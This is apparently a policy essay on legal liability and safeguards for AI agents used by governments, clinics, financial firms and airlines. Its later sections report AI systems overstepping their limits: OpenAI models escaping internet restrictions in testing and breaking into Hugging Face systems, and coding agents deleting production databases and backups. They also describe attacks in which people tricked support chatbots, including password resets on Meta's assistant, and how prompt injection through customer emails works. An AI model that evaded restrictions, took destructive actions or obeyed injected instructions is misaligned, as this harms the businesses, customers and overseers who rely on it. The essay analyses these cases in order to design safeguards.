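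The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the app's users asked more than 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release in March, and that performance was similar to the latest pilot's. At 90% accuracy, well over a thousand answers would have fallen short in some way.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a UK body that publishes tax guidance, asked the GOV.UK chatbot common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot correctly explained whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return, but also said that no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a large bill.

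Another answer was right only for some people. A pensioner with a £33,000 pension asks whether they have to pay back their winter heating payment, and the chatbot answers "No". Repayment depends on whether total income exceeds £35,000, so a pensioner with a few thousand pounds of other income might have to repay. The chatbot then suggests checking this, but many people read only the beginning, as the Munich court observed of newspaper front pages. LITRG found lower accuracy on tax than the official 90%, though its sample was much smaller.

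The Government Digital Service states that the chatbot "does not attempt to provide advice". But a pensioner who asks whether to repay money and reads "No" has received advice in any ordinary sense. LITRG warns that taxpayers are still responsible for following the tax rules.

### The case against binding the state

Governments have good reasons not to promise to honour every answer. If an official misleads one person, as Richmond's adviser did, honouring the advice costs $3,993. If an agent gives the same wrong answer to 100,000 people, honouring it costs about $400 million that the legislature never approved, and the software error has in effect amended the statute. People could also learn which questions produce a generous answer and ask those. But if the state refuses to pay, those 100,000 people bear the $400 million loss, even though the state made the error.

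In *Richmond*, the Supreme Court also worried that a government liable for its advice might give less of it, which would most hurt people who can't afford private advice. The alternative to a tool that makes mistakes is often no answer at all. Blank and Osofsky report that IRS telephone staff answered only 11% of calls in 2021.

A rough comparison shows how strong this argument is. Suppose 100 people need an answer. A telephone line that answers 11% of calls, always correctly, gives 11 right answers. A tool that answers 88% of questions with 90% accuracy gives about 79 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The tool gives 68 more right answers, so it does more good overall unless a wrong answer does nearly eight times as much harm as a right answer does good. The figures come from different countries and services, and people who can't get through may ring again, but the gap is large enough for the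 comparison to be informative.

For a question about a filing deadline, the tool is clearly worth using. For a question about giving away a house, one wrong answer could easily outweigh eight right ones, since a right answer may only save the person a search through the guidance. The argument therefore supports offering the tool but limiting which questions it answers. The argument is also weaker if the government closes the telephone line because the tool exists. Blank and Osofsky note in *Automating Federal Agencies* that the Trump administration has proposed replacing many federal workers with automated systems such as chatbots.

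### Remedies short of binding the state

Blank and Osofsky propose that people who reasonably relied on an official tool should be able to use its answer as a defence against penalties, though they would still owe any tax due. Suppose the gift of the house leads to a £10,000 tax bill and a £1,500 penalty. The giver would pay the £10,000 but not the £1,500. That seems fair if they would have made the gift anyway. But if they would have kept the house had they known about the tax, they are still worse off because of the chatbot. A penalty defence also would not help the swimmer's parents, who paid too much.

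They would go further when a tool gives every user the same statement, and let people hold the agency to that statement unless it conflicts with the law. They would not extend this to answers that depend on what the user enters, because people could leave out awkward facts to get the result they want. The distinction works well for prewritten text, but an agent that composes a new answer for each user would rarely produce a statement that qualified.

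Any such defence depends on proof of what the tool answered. The IRS tool offered no downloadable record until a federal advisory body recommended one in June 2022. LITRG advises people to take screenshots of GOV.UK Chat. Screenshots are useful because users who clear their chats lose access to their earlier questions and answers. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains this, but also encourages users to clear their chats before asking about something new, because this makes answers more accurate. Giving users a dated copy to keep would cost the government very little.

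Blank and Osofsky also recommend that a tool that can't answer a question should automatically offer a way to reach a person. But Richmond spoke to a person twice and got the wrong rule both times. Reaching a person protects the citizen only if the government will stand by that person's answer. The IRS issues written rulings that it will honour for the taxpayer who asked, but they can cost thousands of dollars. Similar but cheaper rulings on a few high-stakes questions, such as whether a long trip will delay citizenship, would help people who now have only the chatbot.

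A legislature can also decide in advance which errors the state will pay for. In 1981 the Supreme Court rejected an estoppel claim from a woman who had failed to apply for Social Security benefits in time. Congress responded in 1989 with a law for people who don't apply because the Social Security Administration has misinformed them about their eligibility. Once they discover the error, the agency treats them as having applied on the day they were misinformed or the day they became eligible, whichever is later. This helps people who were wrongly told they didn't qualify, whom a penalty defence can't help, and it pays them only what the statute already provided for. But the law covers misinformation from an "officer or employee" of the agency, so Congress might have to amend it to protect someone misinformed by a chatbot.

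## How health, finance and consumer rules depend on who receives the answer

Courts deal with a wrong answer after it has harmed someone, while regulators of medicine and finance write rules in advance. Many of their rules, some decades older than language models, require less of a company when a professional stands between its product and the public, because regulators assume the professional will catch errors.

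### Decision software for doctors and for patients

Under US law, software intended to help diagnose or treat a disease is generally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and must clear or approve some of them before companies can sell them. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2022, explains how the agency interprets the exemption but isn't legally binding.

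To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four tests:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

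Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers fails the third test, so it is a device. The FDA's examples of software that can be exempt include a tool that identifies which class of non-prescription allergy medicine is likely to suit a patient and lists the available products for a health professional. The same tool would be a device if a company gave it to the patient, even though the patient can buy any of those medicines without consulting anyone.

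Software that counts as a device does not always go through FDA review, because the agency's policy is not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software. But developers of patient software have less guidance than they once expected. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that a draft of the earlier guidance had promised leniency for certain low-risk decision software for patients and carers, and that the FDA dropped this promise from the final version. The 2026 guidance refers these developers to the agency's general policies on medical software.

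Software isn't exempt just because a doctor uses it, either. The FDA says a tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer can be exempt if the doctor gets the full reports of the studies behind the ranking and can see which ones best match the patient. A similar tool that ranks treatments for depression is a device because it gives the doctor neither the reports nor a way to see which studies match best. The FDA also refuses the exemption to software for urgent decisions, since a professional is unlikely to have time to review its basis. A calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take before a meal is therefore a device both because a patient uses it and because the decision is urgent. The urgency would make it a device even if a nurse used it.

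The fourth test covers most of what a person needs to check an answer: knowledge, access to the records behind it, and time. It doesn't show whether doctors who have these will use them. The FDA mentions automation bias, which it expects to increase in urgent situations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls this point controversial and objects that the FDA's only cited support is a 2004 aeronautics paper. Newer evidence better supports the FDA's concern, but also suggests that removing time pressure is not enough. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, and planted errors still lowered their scores.

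The January revision also relaxed a restriction that may have encouraged doctors to check the software's advice. In 2022 the FDA wanted exempt software to offer more than one recommendation, according to Cooley. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the tests. This spares doctors a list padded with bad options, but it also leaves them with no alternative on the screen to compare the recommendation with.

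### Drugs with and without a doctor

US courts apply similar reasoning to drug warnings. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug normally fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe. If the maker properly disclosed a side effect to doctors, a patient harmed by it generally can't sue the maker for not warning patients directly.

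The doctrine gives the maker less protection when no doctor makes that decision. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a baby in Texas had developed polio after receiving an oral polio vaccine at a public clinic. The package insert described the risk. A nurse at the clinic had read it, but nurses there did not pass such warnings on to parents, and no doctor had considered whether this child should have the vaccine. A federal appeals court held that a manufacturer that has reason to know its vaccine will reach people in this way must see that the warning reaches them too. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, applies the principle more widely, requiring the manufacturer to warn patients directly when it has reason to know that health professionals won't be in a position to reduce the risk.

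The nurse in *Reyes* was in much the same position as a call-centre employee who reads the agent's answers aloud. She was qualified and had the right information, but nobody had made it her job to use it. Her presence was not enough for the court, which cared about whether a professional had exercised judgement.

A company that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter has to show that the public can choose and use it correctly without a doctor. The FDA may expect up to three kinds of study. In a label comprehension study, people read the proposed label and answer questions about it, often about imaginary patients. In a self-selection study, people decide whether the drug is suitable for them, and researchers compare their decisions with their medical histories. In an actual use trial, people take the drug at home with no more help than a shopper would get, and researchers record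 whether they use it correctly.

People can pass one of these studies and fail the next. Someone may understand that people with kidney disease shouldn't take a drug, but not know that they have the disease themselves. Others correctly decide that a drug suits them, then take it for too long. Doctors have prescribed the cholesterol drug lovastatin since the 1980s. Merck tried for years to sell it without a prescription in the US, but the FDA refused, partly because too many people in the studies misjudged whether it was suitable for them.

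In December 2024 the FDA finalised a rule that lets software do part of a doctor's job. If a label alone would not ensure that people choose or use a drug correctly, a company can now seek approval to sell it without a prescription, provided that buyers first complete an extra step, such as a questionnaire in an app. The company must show that the extra step works.

These studies test the drug's label on the people who will read it. Bean and colleagues' experiment shows why that matters for chatbots too, since the models contained far more knowledge than their users got from them. The FDA often demands proof that lay people can manage without a doctor, but it mostly assumes that doctors will check their software. For decision software, it mentions only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation.

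### Messages from a clinic

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies this distinction to AI-written text. When a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, the message must include a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. In an online chat the notice must stay visible throughout, and in a phone call the patient must hear it at the beginning and the end. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt.

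The clinic can leave out both the notice and the instructions if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. This makes sense when the professional reviews it properly, because the patient then receives a message that a clinician endorses. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to keep a clinician involved.

But the law doesn't specify how careful the review must be. A clinician reviewing 60 drafts would need two hours at two minutes each, but only ten minutes at ten seconds each. If ten seconds counts as reading and reviewing, the clinic can drop the notice in either case.

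In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. A careful clinician catches 60% of them, so 20 reach patients uncorrected, while a hurried clinician catches 10%, so 45 do. The result would also be 45 if the clinic skipped the review and included the notice, and the notice prompted patients to catch 10% of the errors themselves. The exemption therefore helps patients only if the review catches more errors than patients would catch with the notice. A hurried review could leave patients worse off, because they lose the warning and the review catches few errors.

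### Investors and borrowers

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, also requires more of firms when they write to the public. Its Rule 2210 defines a retail communication as written material that a firm distributes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A qualified supervisor at the firm must generally approve it before use, and the firm must file some types of retail communication with FINRA. An institutional communication goes only to recipients such as banks, insurers and investors with at least $50 million in assets. The firm needs procedures for reviewing these communications but doesn't have to approve each one in advance. Both retail and institutional communications must be fair and balanced.

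The rule uses wealth as a rough measure of whether someone can look after themselves. A lottery winner with $60 million counts as an institutional investor, while a retired fund manager with $2 million counts as a retail investor. This is crude, but a firm can apply it without testing each investor's knowledge. A firm also can't treat a communication as institutional if it has reason to believe that the recipient will forward it to retail investors. An airline could apply a similar test to an internal agent whose answers staff read aloud to customers.

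Rule 2210 fits conversations with an agent less well. Messages to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days count as correspondence, which a firm has to supervise but need not approve in advance. A chat with one customer looks like correspondence, but an agent that gives 10,000 customers the same wrong answer about a fund has in effect sent them all an unapproved advertisement. FINRA's staff have said that a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three categories, depending on the type and number of recipients. A supervisor can't approve every live answer in advance, but could approve standard answers to the most common questions.

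The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) covers financial contracts made at a distance and has applied since 19 June 2026. According to a European Parliament summary, consumers can ask for human intervention when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots or automated investment advice, so that they better understand how the contract would affect their finances. The legal news site Lexgo reports that they have this right before they sign and, where justified, afterwards.

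This right helps people who know they are confused, but someone who has confidently misunderstood a loan has no reason to ask to speak to a person. The employee who answers may also be using the bank's internal version of the same agent. If that employee reads out the agent's answer, the consumer has had human intervention but no independent check.

### Consumer law and the refund agent

UK consumer law fits the pattern less neatly. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) advises businesses that the same rules apply whether a customer deals with a person or an AI agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says a business is responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

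A passenger is therefore entitled to fair treatment from both the app and the call centre, but the airline has to ensure it differently in the app, where no employee sees the answer first. The CMA uses refunds as an example. A business should take customers' legal rights and its own contract terms into account when it sets up the agent, and test the agent before deployment. Someone with appropriate experience should then regularly review its exchanges with customers, checking, for instance, that it applies the right time limits and amounts. If the agent ignores an extended returns policy, the business should correct it quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

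The CMA also warns that an agent can mislead customers by leaving out information. In the voucher example, the airline could get into trouble for forbidding its agent to mention compensation unless the passenger asks, if passengers need that information to make a decision or exercise a right.

Regular review of past conversations comes too late to help a passenger who has already closed the chat, but it can find errors that nobody complains about. If a reviewer reads 500 randomly chosen conversations out of 500,000 and the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the sample will contain about ten errors. A rarer flaw that affects one conversation in 5,000 would harm 100 passengers, but a sample of 500 would miss it about nine times in ten.

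The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that people who hand more tasks to agents may get worse at spotting errors, and that opaque decisions are harder to contest. Both problems could also affect employees, but an employer can retrain staff who lose the habit of checking, and nobody has that responsibility for customers.

### Two answers to over-reliance in the EU AI Act

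The EU's AI Act deals with over-reliance in two provisions. Article 14 covers people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Companies that build these systems must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stay aware of automation bias, the article's term for over-reliance. Organizations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

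Article 50 requires the provider of an AI system that people talk to, whether or not it is high-risk, to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describes the purpose as helping people avoid over-reliance and decide how far to trust the output. An airline that develops its own chatbot and runs it under its own name counts as the provider.

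Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaching the transparency rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The airline's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it in either the call centre or the app. Article 50 does distinguish between the two. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude AI tools that help customer-service staff communicate with the public, because the customer deals with the employee, not the AI.

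The call-centre employee interacts directly with the agent, but Article 50 makes an exception when it is obvious that one is dealing with AI. The Commission applies this exception to internal assistants for properly trained staff who know they are using AI, and to diagnostic tools for trained health professionals. It doesn't apply it to helpdesk chatbots whose replies people might think a human wrote. It also doesn't accept that people will recognise a chatbot just because they know chatbots exist.

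Under the guidelines, a notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough to comply, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". An agent that makes bookings or negotiates for someone also has to disclose whom it is acting for. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including health advice, financial advice and complaint handling.

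Under Article 14, an overseer should have the training to recognise a bad output and the authority to reverse it. Under Article 50, an airline passenger learns only that the answer came from a machine. That may prompt some passengers to phone the airline, but it doesn't show them the membership record or the compensation rule. EU law sorts systems mainly by how much harm they could do, so in this respect it is stricter about some systems with a human overseer than about an ordinary public chatbot without one.

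### Whether reviewers review

The FDA's exemption, AB 3030 and the Commission's reading of Article 50 all depend on a professional or an employee reviewing what the AI produces, regardless of how many errors that person catches. The experienced radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms would still qualify as reviewers under these rules.

The rules differ in what they count as review. The FDA's fourth test is whether the software gives professionals enough information to review it, and the review itself is left to them. AB 3030 requires that a professional has read the message. The European Commission warns companies not to avoid the Article 50 notice by pointing to the "mere possibility" that a human could step in. An airline, for example, could not drop the notice from its app just because a supervisor can watch the chats. A service that mixes AI and human replies must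 disclose which are AI-generated, unless people acting as the customer's main point of contact have properly reviewed and sent them.

Token human review has been an issue in EU data protection law for longer. As the law blog Inside Privacy explains, the law protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and gives them a right to human review. In December 2023 the EU's highest court made it harder for companies to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender decided whether to grant the loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Like the court in *Reyes*, it looked at what the human had actually contributed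 to the decision.

Lawmakers may still have good reason to keep the exemptions. If the FDA regulated every tool that suggests treatments to doctors, many useful ones would arrive late or never. Doctors also already ignore a good deal of correct advice, and even an imperfect reviewer can catch more errors than the patient would. The exemptions are hardest to defend where an organisation can claim them without giving reviewers enough time, because it then saves money on both the review and the safeguard the review was supposed to replace.

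### Workers on the receiving end

Employees get more protection than customers in some respects, so protection does not depend simply on whether someone is inside or outside the organisation. The AI Act treats systems used to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor workers as high-risk. Once those rules apply, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

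The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition are the clearest case of staff getting more protection than the public. The Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, Article 50 requires the deployer to tell people that such a system is in use. An airline, for example, may not use software to detect anger in its call-centre employees' voices, but it could use the software on passengers who call if it told them and complied with other rules, including those on personal data.

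Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, protects people who work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. It was adopted in 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. Without that protection, reviewers may approve decisions they know are wrong because they could lose their jobs for disagreeing with the system too often. The FDA's test and AB 3030 do not address this problem.

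Some of this protection fits the argument about checking, because a suspended rider can check the decision no better than the passenger can. The same employee may overrule the refund agent and later be wrongly refused leave by the human-resources agent, so the law has reason to treat that employee differently in the two cases.

But workers also need protection because they depend on their employer for wages, however well they can check a decision. An employee may see exactly why a decision is wrong and still be afraid to challenge it. Customers can usually take their business elsewhere, though a person who depends on a state benefit can't. A worker's dependence can therefore justify stricter rules inside an organisation than outside it.

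Rules that focus on the public can also leave regulators knowing little about how companies use AI internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examines laws and proposals from 2025 that cover the most capable AI models. Users report problems with a released model and outside researchers test it, but when a company uses a model only internally, regulators learn mostly what the company chooses or is required to tell them. California's and New York's laws cover internal use, but the paper criticises them for leaving key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Under a proposed US federal law, regulators could enforce the rules only after a company had released a system externally.

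These laws deal with AI developers, and an airline's call-centre tool is far less dangerous than an unreleased frontier model. But the airline's internal agent can also do harm without giving anyone a wrong answer. If it copies passport details to the wrong place, a rule that depends on who receives its answers won't protect the passengers.

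## Who can reach the agent and what the agent can reach

How much harm an agent can do depends on access, meaning who can give it input, and authority, meaning the data it can read and the actions it can take. An airline can set the two separately. It could open a chatbot to everyone but let it read only published fare rules, or let an agent change anything in the booking system but allow only ten engineers to use it.

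Anyone can usually use a public-facing agent, so it should have narrow authority. Internal agents often have broad authority, and their users are usually known. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes this contrast at AI companies. Outside customers reach a model through interfaces that limit and log what they do, and a customer chatbot can't run code on the company's servers. An internal research system may be able to run code there, read the company's private software and start training new models.

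Some employees can rewrite an internal system's standing instructions and could make it cause harm, either deliberately or by writing a bad prompt, so known users aren't always safe. But a company has a limited number of employees and can train them, trace what they did and dismiss them, while it can do little of this with strangers.

### People who try to trick the agent

Some strangers want refunds they aren't owed, discounts that don't exist or other people's data. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* reports that in 2023 someone talked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Tahoe SUV for $1. A chatbot that can only talk can't complete the sale, so someone at the dealership still has a chance to refuse.

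In March 2026, Meta launched a support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could act on users' accounts as well as answer questions. Meta (2026) announced that the assistant would resolve account problems from start to finish, including by resetting passwords, and would typically respond in under five seconds. Meta also began offering it to people who couldn't log in.

Hackers used Meta's AI support to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Reuters reported that these included the dormant Obama White House page and the accounts of the retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. The total is probably a maximum, because Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that its count for that state could include owners who had recovered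 their own accounts.

Meta and outside experts explained the breach differently. Security experts told Reuters that the hackers had persuaded the chatbot to reset passwords without independent proof of identity. Meta wrote in its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), that the AI tool "functioned as intended". The company blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address a person gave belonged to the account. So the system sent password reset links to strangers, who could log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity.

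Either way, the missing safeguard was a check outside the conversation. An honest user who has lost access to an old email address can make the same request as the thief, for a reset link sent to a new address, and tell the same story, so even a very capable model can't distinguish them from the conversation alone. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

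Meta switched off the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it discovered the breach. It also promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar systems. Meta paused only the password recovery experiment and left its other AI support running, according to internal documents cited by the New York Times and reported by Android Authority. This is a reasonable response if the other tools have working checks, which Meta would need to establish in its review.

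The owners of the stolen accounts had little chance to catch the error because they weren't in the conversation, whereas a passenger who gets a wrong answer about a voucher at least sees the answer. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, noticed several reset attempts and got her account back in five to ten minutes, but other owners may have learned of the theft only when they couldn't log in.

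Fraudsters sometimes fool call centre staff too, but each call takes up the fraudster's time, and an employee who has been fooled once may be more careful next time. A trick that works on an agent can work in thousands of conversations at once, until the company changes the agent or the system behind it. People who find such a trick can also share it. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites messages in a Telegram group suggesting that hackers knew about the Instagram weakness well before Meta did.

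### Children and people in crisis

Open access also lets in people who are easily harmed. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in their own states' courts. Iowa alleges that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

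The states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They want courts to order changes to the product and award penalties and damages under consumer protection law, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. These include parental controls, reminders to take a break, and safeguards to reduce teenagers' exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. The company intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, and requires a parent's or guardian's permission for those under 18. It says that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or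 productivity.

Even an accurate average could hide the teenagers who matter most here, those who use ChatGPT far more than the rest. If one in 50 spent five hours a day talking to it and the others spent eight minutes, the average would be about 14 minutes. A company that opens a chatbot to the public has to consider unusual users as well as typical ones.

These suits concern a chatbot that people can talk to about anything, for as long as they like. Few people will confide in an airline's refund agent, and it has no reason to simulate friendship. But the airline can't choose who opens the chat. Someone asking about a bereavement fare has just lost a relative, and a stranded passenger may be a 15-year-old travelling alone. An employee on the phone would probably notice that the caller was a child or in distress and stop talking about fares. The airline has to prepare its agent for such conversations,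 even though they have little to do with refunds.

Employees can be in crisis too, so a company can't ignore the problem when it builds an internal agent. But the company knows who its employees are, and they usually have colleagues who might notice that something is wrong.

### The danger from agents inside an organisation

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 involved agents that the public couldn't reach. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A coalition of 15 US states has demanded answers from OpenAI, alleging that the model operated without adequate safeguards or oversight (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency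 From OpenAI*).

Ordinary product testing would probably have missed this danger. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators mostly test a model through an external interface before its release, while the risks of internal use depend on the company's own monitoring and permissions. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

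*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first real-world series of "bounded" loss-of-control incidents occurred in 2026. Bounded incidents could do great damage, but people can still contain them. All of the incidents in the series began with AI systems that companies were using internally, and they involved every leading AI company.

Employees of these companies can't watch everything their agents do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. The engineers who run the agents presumably read some of the results too, so people probably see more than that. But the argument for lighter safeguards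 on internal agents depends on an employee reviewing the output before it takes effect, and much of this work happens too fast for that.

Ordinary firms have had accidents of the same kind. PocketOS is a startup that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the startup's backups and its production database, which held the live data those businesses were using. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor is made by the company whose support bot had invented a login policy a year earlier. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

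The cloud provider, Railway, carried out the agent's command without asking anyone to confirm it, and the latest available backup was three months old, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. PC Gamer reports that the incident ended well because Railway stepped in. Before then, the damage had spread well beyond PocketOS to its customers, some of whom "literally cannot operate their businesses without us", the company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. These customers, car rental firms, had never used the agent, and nobody had tried to attack it.

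More such cases have appeared since. In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a television show's finished season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. In the same month that Meta launched its public assistant, one of its internal agents exposed sensitive user data to people not authorised to see it, according to a report cited by Tangermann. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells security products and has an interest in a high count.

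### Different dangers, different safeguards

These incidents show that restricting an agent to staff does not make it safe. An agent that can delete a company's records needs tight limits on its permissions even if its only user is a careful engineer.

But PocketOS needed different safeguards than the airline's passengers did. A clear notice that the agent was an AI, or an easy way to complain about its answers, would not have saved the database. A confirmation step and a separate backup might have, but neither would help a silver member if the agent wrongly told them they would get only their fare back. The objection that internal agents are more dangerous therefore supports having different safeguards for the two uses.

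The evidence doesn't show whether public-facing agents or staff agents are more dangerous overall. Cyera counted only cases without an attacker, which excluded the Instagram breach. A deleted database is also more likely to make the news than a wrongly issued voucher. The incidents at AI companies involved some of the most capable systems, working on tasks that an airline wouldn't give its refund agent.

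An invented example shows how easily the ranking can change. Suppose the airline's app produces 9,000 surviving errors a year and each costs a passenger $400, for a total of $3.6 million. Suppose an internal agent could also destroy the booking database, at a cost of $50 million. If the chance of that is 5% a year, the expected loss is $2.5 million and the app looks worse. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $5 million and the internal agent looks worse. The airline probably can't tell which figure is right, but it has to guard against both dangers either way.

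### Combining access and authority

Sorting agents by access and authority explains these incidents better than sorting them into internal and public-facing.

| | Narrow authority | Broad authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Known users** | A call-centre agent that can read a booking and suggest an answer to an employee | A coding agent that can delete a company's live database, as at PocketOS |
| **Open access** | A chatbot that answers only from published guidance, such as GOV.UK Chat | A support tool that can send a password reset link for other people's accounts, as at Instagram |

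When an agent has known users and narrow authority, the main danger is a wrong answer that the employee fails to catch. Opening the agent to the public makes wrong answers more likely to go unnoticed and lets in people who want to misuse it, though they gain little if it can only repeat public information. Broad authority makes accidents more harmful even when every user is honest.

An agent that anyone can reach and that has broad authority is the hardest to defend, partly because attackers can keep trying. GOV.UK Chat's guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to trick it, but a true success rate of 0.6% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 60 successes. These might mean 60 embarrassing screenshots for a chatbot that only answers questions, but 60 thefts for an agent that can pay refunds or open accounts. Criminals would also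 learn from their failures, so later attempts might succeed more often.

Screening out suspicious users is difficult when nearly everyone is honest. Suppose one in every 1,000 account recovery requests is fraudulent, and a filter stops 99% of the fraudulent requests but also blocks 1% of the honest ones. In 100,000 requests, it would stop 99 fraudulent ones and block 999 honest ones, about ten times as many. Many of the people blocked would be those account recovery is meant to help, such as someone who has lost both a phone and an old email address. Loosening the filter would help them but let more fraud through.

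A deployer can avoid some of this by reducing access or authority. If passengers have to log in before they can ask for a refund, the airline can let the agent reach only that passenger's booking. Anyone can still open an account and try to trick the agent, but they can't use it to reach a stranger's booking. This is harder with account recovery, because the people who need it can't log in. Before launching its assistant, Meta had long faced complaints that people who lost their accounts couldn't get human help, so giving the assistant no authority over passwords would also have had a drawback.

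For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers whose agents worked in customer support, IT, corporate services and other fields. The developers often reduced risk by limiting how independently an agent could act and how complex its goals could be, which also made the agent less useful. The company's security team had noticed one IT agent trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level folder that contains all the others.

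Lee and colleagues found that developers typically set an agent's limits in its written instructions. One developer worried that these limits were "not really constraints" because an agent could break them. This is a serious weakness in an agent with broad authority, whether the agent misunderstands a task or a stranger persuades it to ignore the rules. A limit in the booking system would hold in both cases, as long as the agent couldn't change that limit.

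Outsiders can send input to an internal agent even if only staff can log in. Suppose the airline builds an agent that reads complaint emails, looks up the bookings and proposes refunds to an employee. Anyone with the airline's email address can give this agent input. The agent's language model receives both the airline's instructions and the customer's email as text, so it may treat a sentence in the email as an instruction. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for a deliberate attempt to exploit this weakness, and experts also applied the term to the Instagram breach.

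The employee may never see the sentence that misled the agent, because the agent's summary leaves it out. If the agent only proposes refunds, the employee can still compare the proposal with the booking. If it can also change bookings or email passengers' details without approval, a stranger may be able to misuse that authority without logging in. Agents that screen job applications, agents that read suppliers' invoices and coding agents that look up answers on the web have the same weakness.

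## Safeguards for agents whose answers no employee checks

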